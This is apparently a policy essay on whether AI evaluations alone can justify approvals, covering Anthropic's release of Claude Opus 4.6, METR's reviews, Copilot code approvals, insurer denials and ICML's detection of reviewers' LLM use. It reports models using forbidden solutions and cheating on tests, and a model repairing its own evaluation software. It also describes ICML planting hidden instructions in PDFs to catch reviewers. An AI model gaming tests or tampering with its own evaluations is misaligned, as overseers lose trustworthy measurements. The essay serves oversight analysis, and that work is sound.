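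Anthropic has promised not to rely solely on human judgment when deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its earlier policy called for those safeguards once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, but by early 2026 the company could no longer settle that question with tests. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than "rely solely" on them, it would write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. The promise does not limit the use of tests that AI systems run or grade.

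In October 2024 Anthropic removed prespecified evaluations from its policy, which it thought might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. The policy instead began to require a written case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. The case could include independent human grounds for release, but the policy did not require any.

### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while version 2.2 of the policy was in force. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the approval process. The biology and cybersecurity teams and a newly formed group, "Takeoff Intel", tested the model and wrote a capabilities report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two made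 the decision after the company had consulted outside experts on the final results.

This satisfies a signature rule and adds a team whose job is to find fault. But that team works for the same company and reviewed a report the testers had written, so it was better placed to catch weak reasoning than to notice that a test had not been run.

One of the main questions was whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could do all the work of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If it had, Anthropic would have had to argue that it had found and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

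Anthropic had set marks on a group of research benchmarks. Scores below them would have made it easy to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, but the model roughly met them. It scored 0.6124 on one suite of research tasks, where the mark was 0.6. On a task to speed up computer code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup and a 190-fold speedup with the standard one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. However, the model passed only 65.83% of the complex tests for a new compiler, where the mark was 90%. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were no longer useful for ruling out the threshold, and relied instead on "qualitative impressions" and a staff survey.

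Here, unlike in the release-committee example, the automated tests gave cause for concern and human opinion justified the release. The release would have complied with a non-sufficiency rule on this point, because the finding did not rest on an AI evaluation. An approval can therefore satisfy the rule with quite weak human evidence.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software. The company included people in infrastructure and general research roles because heavy users of Claude might have work that is unusually easy to automate.

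Of the 16 respondents, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who put the model at or near the threshold. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 of 16.

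Anthropic had a fair reason to query those answers, but it reports no such follow-up with the eleven who said no. One of them might have misread the question in the other direction, for instance by imagining a senior researcher. Following up only with the people who said yes can lower the count of yes answers but not raise it. The five may also have guessed from the follow-up that their answers had surprised the assessors, and so which answer the assessors expected.

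The system card gives "none of the 16" in its conclusions on page 14 and the original answers on page 186. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, but someone who read only the conclusions would think the staff had been unanimous from the start.

Anthropic also set no pass mark beforehand. It expected a model at the threshold to receive "many" yes answers across most or all areas of work, and five may not have been many. Anthropic could have left the figure at five, explained why it discounted some of the answers, and reached the same decision, with a record that outsiders would find easier to trust. Even 0 of 16 is weak evidence about the whole staff. If the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of technical staff could still have believed that the model could replace a junior researcher (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

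Anthropic also had evidence from internal use that might have been stronger. It found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold requires *full* automation, so a list of such failures is direct evidence that the model has not reached it, and a second person could check each one. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or say who had judged them.

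### Human evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic had much better evidence from human participants about biological weapons. In one trial, experts with doctorates worked out a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, some with help from Opus 4.6. The protocols written with its help averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned if the average had been below 1.8.

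The company lowered that threshold from 4.5 after further analysis and talks with experts. Opus 4.6 met both the old and new thresholds. A later model whose users averaged three failures, however, would have caused concern under the old threshold but not the new one. The comparison with Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 failures, is also hard to interpret because they had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

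In a second trial, 20 molecular biologists wrote plans for novel biological work. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also put questions to the model and found it useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently capable of original ideas.

Judged by the three conditions for an independent human ground, the evidence compares as follows.

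| Evidence for Opus 4.6 | Free of AI production and selection? | Can a person explain it? | Could it have counted against release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | No: Claude helped to debug and analyse the tests | Partly | Yes, and it did |
| Staff survey | Apparently | Respondents gave reasons, but anonymously | Yes at first, less so after the one-sided follow-up |
| Virology trial | People wrote the protocols with the model's help, which was what the trial measured | Yes | Yes, against a stated mark |
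| Questioning by specialists | Apparently | Yes, though Anthropic published only a summary | Yes, but with no stated mark |
| One week of tests with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Unclear | The system card describes the biology test but gives no result | Unclear |

Anthropic called the biological rule-out "less clear" than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might misuse the model and how.

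### When a model repairs its own tests

In the same system card, Anthropic disclosed that it used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. It did not think this risk was significant here, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals.

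Part of this defence is circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals came from automated tests. If the model helped repair the software used for those tests, their results cannot fully establish that the repairs were trustworthy. Anthropic does not specify which software the model repaired. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also examined the model, and their findings are less affected by this problem.

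The defence also covers only deliberate interference. Suppose a grading program rejects some valid answers, and a model tries to fix it but makes it accept some invalid ones. The score is then wrong without any deliberate interference. Anthropic has warned of a related risk, that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic tried out a Claude-based comparison of results across its autonomy tests, which found grading failures, broken task rules and problems with the format of submissions. The company thought these faults had not changed its overall findings, because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Taking the best of 30 attempts protects against random failures, such as a grader losing one result in five by chance, but not against a grader that wrongly rejects a whole type of solution, because it will reject that type in every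 attempt.

The comparison also showed that Opus 4.6 used forbidden solutions in two parts of the task of speeding up code. People reading transcripts had found the same behaviour in Opus 4.5. Anthropic plans to use Claude more widely to monitor its tests, which is sensible if people keep reading a random sample of transcripts.

### Who approves a risk report now

Anthropic rewrote its policy three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. The latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article of 12 November credited to Zinner and a bot, still linked to version 3.4 and reported that the policy page had nothing newer than the August risk report.

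Under this version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any plans that depend on it. After approving it, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help govern the company. The board and Trust have to approve only if the argument relies heavily on the claim that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

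External review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

The policy is stricter about who can do a review than about when one is required. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a family member, partner or housemate at Anthropic. Reviewers should know how evaluations can mislead, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

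However, the reviewer receives the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to make the review earlier and may later require it before the board's own review. Until then, a compulsory review can expose a bad approval or inform the next one, but the company cannot base its approval on it.

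A critical review also does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company once committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic commits to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor, though it remains free to pause in others.

Anthropic's most relevant recommendation for a rule against approving on AI evaluations alone covers cases where AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Anthropic says analyses of threats from AI should then meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The recommendation doesn't specify what would meet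 the standard, so a generous reader might accept clean results from four graders in the same model family.

Justifying releases when models help run the tests became a pressing problem in November 2026. On 9 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

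Both statements can be true, but together they expose a gap in the rule on external review. The policy requires external review of reports on a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it only on the basis of a forecast, and no existing model has, it could argue that its next report needs no reviewer. That would defeat the purpose of letting a forecast trigger the threshold. The drafters could close the gap by requiring review as soon as Anthropic meets the threshold, whether through a forecast or an existing model.

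### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided capability tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", which could include questioning by human experts or laboratory trials. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, reviewed the results and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board could reverse. Deep dives are well suited to providing human grounds for approval that are independent of AI evaluations, but the framework let the advisory group decide when to ask for one and what it should contain.

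Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 editions, used automated "early warning" tests to show when a model was nearing a critical capability level. Once a model reached such a level, a corporate governance body had to judge its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The framework did not specify how much of that evidence had to come from people.

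| Company | What its policy requires of people | Human evidence it has used or allowed for without a general requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it and two executives approve it; an outsider reviews it in defined cases | Trials with participants, questioning by specialists, staff surveys |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | An internal group advises and leadership decides | Deep dives, outside evaluations |
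| Google DeepMind (2025) | A governance body accepts the safety case | Expert and external testing |

All three put people in charge of the release decision, but none guaranteed that those people would have evidence from outside the automated tests. A company could stop running human trials and still follow its policy on most releases.

### Later models and the R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's later system cards include estimates of how quickly its models are improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. These figures come from trends in benchmark scores, so they don't rely on a single test that has become too easy. But if a model helped to run or grade the benchmarks, its mistakes also affect the trend.

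Anthropic has also asked Claude for its opinion of the argument. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The assessment covers whether models like Claude might cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's wishes. Claude could point out a missing step or an inconsistency, and Anthropic should take such criticism seriously. But Claude's approval should not count as a separate ground for release, since a dangerous model might also approve.

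Anthropic's R&D Automation Index raises a related difficulty because, as the company noted, it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic introduced the index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", and the estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

If Claude exaggerates its own part in the work, the index will make the company more cautious than it needs to be, but it would be more dangerous for Claude to give people too much credit, because the index would then understate how far automation has gone. Researchers who did the work could check for either bias with modest effort by rating a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to tell 26% from 15% or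 40%.

Anthropic has compared automated and human testers more directly. It aimed to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match or exceed its bug-bounty programme, in which hundreds of outsiders earn rewards for reporting them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and completed the goal on 6 October. This is good practice because the human findings provide a standard independent of the system. But the result applies to one kind of safeguard over five months. Even a system that finds more jailbreaks in total can miss some that people would find, so the company would lose some coverage by ending the bounties.

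### One model, three time horizons

Even when a test produces an exact number, a person may still have to make the main decision. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

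The estimate must be lowest when every such attempt counts as a failure and highest when every one counts as a success. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under every scoring rule except the one that counts these attempts as failures.

More automated runs cannot settle whether a cheated attempt should count as a success or a failure. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability if the model cheated because it could not do the task, and counting it as a failure understates that ability if the model cheated because that was quicker. Someone has to read the attempts to find out why it cheated. The cheating also matters in itself, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules. A developer should choose its scoring method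 before it sees the results and publish the figures from the other methods beside the main one, so that nobody can pick whichever number permits the release.

### What METR could check for itself

The fullest outside check of a developer's reasoning so far is METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the private version of the August risk report. The policy did not automatically require this review, because Anthropic had not yet concluded that it had crossed the threshold.

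Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". With access to the private version, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures there. The public wording was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

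METR's wider study found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold requires a doubling, which lies well inside that interval, so the data alone could not show whether the threshold had been met. Outsiders could not have reproduced the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes the internal models.

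The study also shows how much staff estimates can differ from measured results. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured progress had roughly doubled. The two numbers measure different things, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' output does not double progress. Still, a committee that used the staff estimates as its independent human evidence would reach a very different conclusion from one that looked at the measured trend.

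METR analysed data supplied by Anthropic rather than running its own experiments, so it could detect a misleading summary or a poor inference more easily than a fault in the original measurements. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For example, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of the reasoning behind that figure is missing from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on it.

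METR's funding gives some grounds for that trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. But AI companies give it access and free model use, which it uses for evaluation, research and engineering, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews. METR should disclose whether a developer's own models helped to analyse that developer's data, since otherwise part of an independent review could come from the system under review without readers knowing.

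### The case that Claude evaluates Claude

A critic can make this case almost entirely from Anthropic's publications. Claude helped debug and analyse the tests of Opus 4.6, compared results across them, rated its own share of the company's research, and reviewed the August risk assessment. Anthropic also plans to have AI search the logs of all its critical development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. People approve the result, but some version of Claude, the product they are approving, has processed much of what they read.

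Trust in Anthropic has become part of the argument about its releases. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made in the other direction, including delaying the Mythos model and publishing extensive reports and system cards.

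Co-founder Sam McCandlish answered the concern about METR's review more directly in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster.

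Anthropic's strongest defence is that the critic's list mixes very different uses of AI. People could not search millions of log entries themselves, and an AI search that finds one real problem is worth having. For Opus 4.6, the automated autonomy tests did not support the rule-out, and people carried out the main biological trials, so it would be wrong to conclude that Claude approved its own release.

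The critic is right about the tests themselves. Outside reviewers saw the results after Claude had worked on the software that produced them, and models from one family tend to share mistakes even without harmful intent. Anthropic reports no check to separate the model's true scores from the effects of its repairs to that software. It could ask an engineer who understands each change Claude made to the evaluation code to explain it in writing, and then have people grade a random sample of the affected runs by hand.

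## Applying the rule to code changes, insurance claims and paper reviews

A release committee may meet only a few times a year, so it can afford two days of an expert's time for each severe risk. Software companies and health insurers make far more decisions, often hundreds or thousands a day. To see whether they could follow a non-sufficiency rule, start with the number of reviewers they would need:

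reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per independent review ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day

If a company has 300 developers who each propose 44 code changes a month, it must decide on about 630 changes each working day, assuming 21 working days a month. Forty-four is roughly the average per developer that He, Agarwal and colleagues found at one software company in April 2026 (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). Suppose an independent review takes an hour, in which the reviewer reads the change before seeing any AI comments, tests it herself and writes down why it is safe to merge. If each full-time reviewer has six hours a day for this, the company needs 105 of them. At the earlier average of 21 changes per developer a month, it would have needed 50.

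Now suppose the company has only 30 reviewers, who can handle 180 changes a day. It could merge only changes that a person has reviewed, but the queue would then grow by 450 a day and reach 9,000 within 20 working days unless developers proposed fewer changes.

The company could instead review a random 180 of the 630 changes. If five of the 630 have a serious defect and reviewers catch 80% of the defects they meet, this stops about 1.1 defects a day. The company would stop more by fully reviewing risky changes first. If 90 changes affect logins, payments or safety tests, and three of the five defects are among them, reviewing all 90 stops 2.4 defects. The reviewers can spend their remaining time on a random sixth of the other changes, which brings the total to about 2.7.

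Under either plan, most changes are approved on an AI evaluation alone, so the rule has to exempt them explicitly. Otherwise, someone will sign off on them without reading them. A fixed list of files should determine which changes are risky. If an AI system makes that decision instead and nobody checks it, a low-risk verdict is enough to approve the change.

The company can also fit all the reviews into the available time by shortening each one. Thirty reviewers have a total of 10,800 minutes a day, or 17 minutes per change. This is the easiest option to slip into because nobody has to announce it. A rule should therefore specify what a review must include, so that managers can't meet a target by cutting reviews short.

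### Requiring a human approval for code

On GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, developers propose changes through pull requests. A repository (a project's store of code) can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can also review pull requests. By default it leaves a comment, which GitHub says does not count towards the required approvals.

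According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the required approvals since 1 September 2026. They can limit this to certain file paths, and the option is off by default. If a repository requires one approval and its administrator turns the option on without other restrictions, Copilot's approval alone can satisfy the requirement.

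GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes several settings that help to keep a person in the decision:

- The repository can require approval from a named team for particular files. If only people belong to the team, Copilot cannot supply that approval.
- It can require approval from someone other than the last person to change the code.
- It can cancel existing approvals when the code changes.
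- It can limit who may bypass these rules. Administrators can give this power to automated apps as well as people, so they should check the list.

When Copilot writes a change, the person who asked for it can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number. Someone else must approve it. An organisation that lets Copilot approve changes should test whether GitHub would count Copilot's approval of a change Copilot wrote.

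Two features of Copilot's reviews weaken their independence. Copilot follows the review instructions in the proposed version of the code, not the version already in use, so the person or AI agent proposing a change can edit those instructions in the same pull request. Organisations should require a human team to approve any change to the instruction files. Every review now also includes Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. People who read it before judging the change themselves may anchor on it, as people did in the experiments on the order of review.

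All these settings enforce a signature rule. A team member can still approve a change with one click and without giving a reason, so the organisation also needs to require a written reason, at least for risky files.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

He and colleagues studied how review changes when developers produce much more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025.

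The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Converting these percentages into numbers gives a rough picture of who reviewed the extra work:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
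|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| AI review | 19 | 260 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, but most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that they had less attention for each pull request, although some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

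Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth waited at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell further because the company sent fewer changes through this kind of review. Late in the study, it also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written code more often. After merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from chance, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

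The lost human reviews may not have been preventing many serious faults, which would count against requiring a person's independent ground for every routine change. The data can't settle this, because a revert appears only after someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. Security holes can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but their share stayed low because other pull requests rose faster. The researchers had no incident records, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

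The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending for coding tools, so its figures may not be typical. Findings from open-source projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. At He and colleagues' company, too, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Neither result suggests that reviewers paid less attention to code because AI wrote it.

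The contributors that the open-source study calls "fleet operators" had much less review, and the review rate for their changes fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little previous ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A repository could require more review for newcomers' changes, which are presumably more likely to contain a mistake about how the project works.

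### When Claude writes most of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. Anthropic counts the lines it can attribute to Claude, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the code a person read.

Another of its figures is a better measure of the burden on reviewers. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reading one engineer's daily output took half an hour in 2024, it would now take four hours at the same speed. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

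An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a strong argument for using it, because engineers had missed those bugs. But the other two thirds would still have reached users. The test also included only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude.

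When Claude writes and reviews the same change, it may overlook the same mistake both times. A company that uses Claude this way should keep human review for code where a missed mistake would do the most harm, including the software that tests and monitors its models. Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of changes that a person reviews, which an outsider would need to judge whether Anthropic does this.

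### State laws on denying care

American health insurers often decide whether treatment is "medically necessary" before they agree to pay for it. As of April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on the use of AI in coverage decisions, according to a count by the health-policy organisation KFF, reported by Digital Health Insights. The National Association of Independent Review Organizations (NAIRO, 2026), a trade body, lists five states that bar AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, though the wording of their laws is quite different.

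| State | Limit on denials |
|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may decide medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. |
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even partly. The regulator may inspect an insurer's use of such a system at any time. |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | A health care provider must review the case independently before the insurer denies it, and may not rely solely on another source. |
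| Maryland | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the provider's role in the decision. |
| Colorado | The trade body includes it, but KFF's text mentions it only for general AI protections in consumer law. |

Arizona's law, summarised in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), comes closest to requiring a human basis for the decision that is independent of the software. California and Texas strictly limit who or what can make the decision, but a doctor who glances at a software recommendation and signs could argue that she made the decision herself.

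All these rules mainly restrict denials, so an insurer can usually let software approve care. The rule for a model release follows the same logic, but it restricts only approvals.

Many patients fall outside the state laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself. Federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. The state laws also focus on medical necessity and may not cover a denial made because the policy excludes the treatment. An insurer could exploit this by recording a medical judgement as an administrative one.

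Under the rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people in the federal Medicare programme, insurers may use AI to help make predictions, such as how long a patient will need to stay in a facility. But they cannot rely solely on AI to decide medical necessity, according to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024). They must consider the individual patient's condition, including the medical history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

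The federal government applies a similar limit in WISeR, a trial that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare, but a clinician must confirm a negative decision before the company issues it. In June 2025, insurers covering nearly eight in ten Americans pledged that medical professionals would review all clinical denials. The pledge is voluntary and, as the trade body describes it, sets no minimum standard for these reviews.

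### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the insurer Cigna were already signing its denials when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated it in March 2023. A program called PxDx checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, in an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

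At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor had spent ten minutes on each patient's file, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 156 doctors working full time for two months. Much of the program's saving came from skipping the review that the signature implied.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it helped to pay doctors faster, and that the patients had already received their care. A denial after treatment leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't stop the treatment. A rule that covered only "artificial intelligence" might have missed PxDx, whereas California's law also covers algorithms and other software tools.

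Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the denials were wrong.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's program, nH Predict, concerns care that patients were still receiving. The program uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the program, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Staff could in principle disagree with the program, but if they did so often they would miss their target.

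The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict program in place of doctors' judgement to end Medicare Advantage patients' care too early. UnitedHealth says that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict does not make those decisions but is a guide to the care a patient may need.

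The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal their denials, and that over 90% of the appealed denials are reversed. If both numbers are right, out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal and at least 180 win. That is disturbing, but we can't apply the 90% rate to all the program's denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, which might be only a few or tens of thousands.

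In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether it had followed Medicare's rules. In May 2026, KFF reported that patients' class actions over algorithms used to deny claims were still pending, but it did not name the insurers.

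### How ICML caught reviewers using language models

Scientific conferences also depend on people's independent judgement, and their reviewers have an incentive to hand the work to a language model. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each of its 2026 reviewers one of two policies. Policy A forbade any use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish their own review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their papers if they were willing to follow it when reviewing other people's.

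ICML tested compliance by hiding instructions in the papers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, for a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and copied the model's answer, the phrases would usually appear. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen, so an innocent reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

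ICML's organisers found and deleted 795 reviews that broke the rules, written by 506 reviewers who had all agreed not to use language models. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half their reviews, and deleted the rest of those reviewers' reviews. Many of the 506 were "reciprocal" reviewers, who review other papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reciprocal reviewers, or about 2% of all submissions. The penalty was severe, and it also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

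The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so they made up a larger share of Policy A reviews. The true number of violations must have been higher than 795. In ICML's tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, so the organisers could have missed up to one in five reviews copied directly from those models. They would also have missed almost everyone who rewrote the model's answer, and the method was publicly known for most of the review period.

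This exercise detected forbidden use, which is easier than detecting excessive reliance. A Policy B reviewer could ask a model to explain a paper, adopt its opinion and write the review in her own words. The hidden phrases would not show how much of the judgement was hers.

### What other venues allow

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each paper received a clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation to accept or reject. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on some points, including technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but a survey cannot establish that the AI reviews were more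 accurate, because respondents may have liked detailed comments that were wrong.

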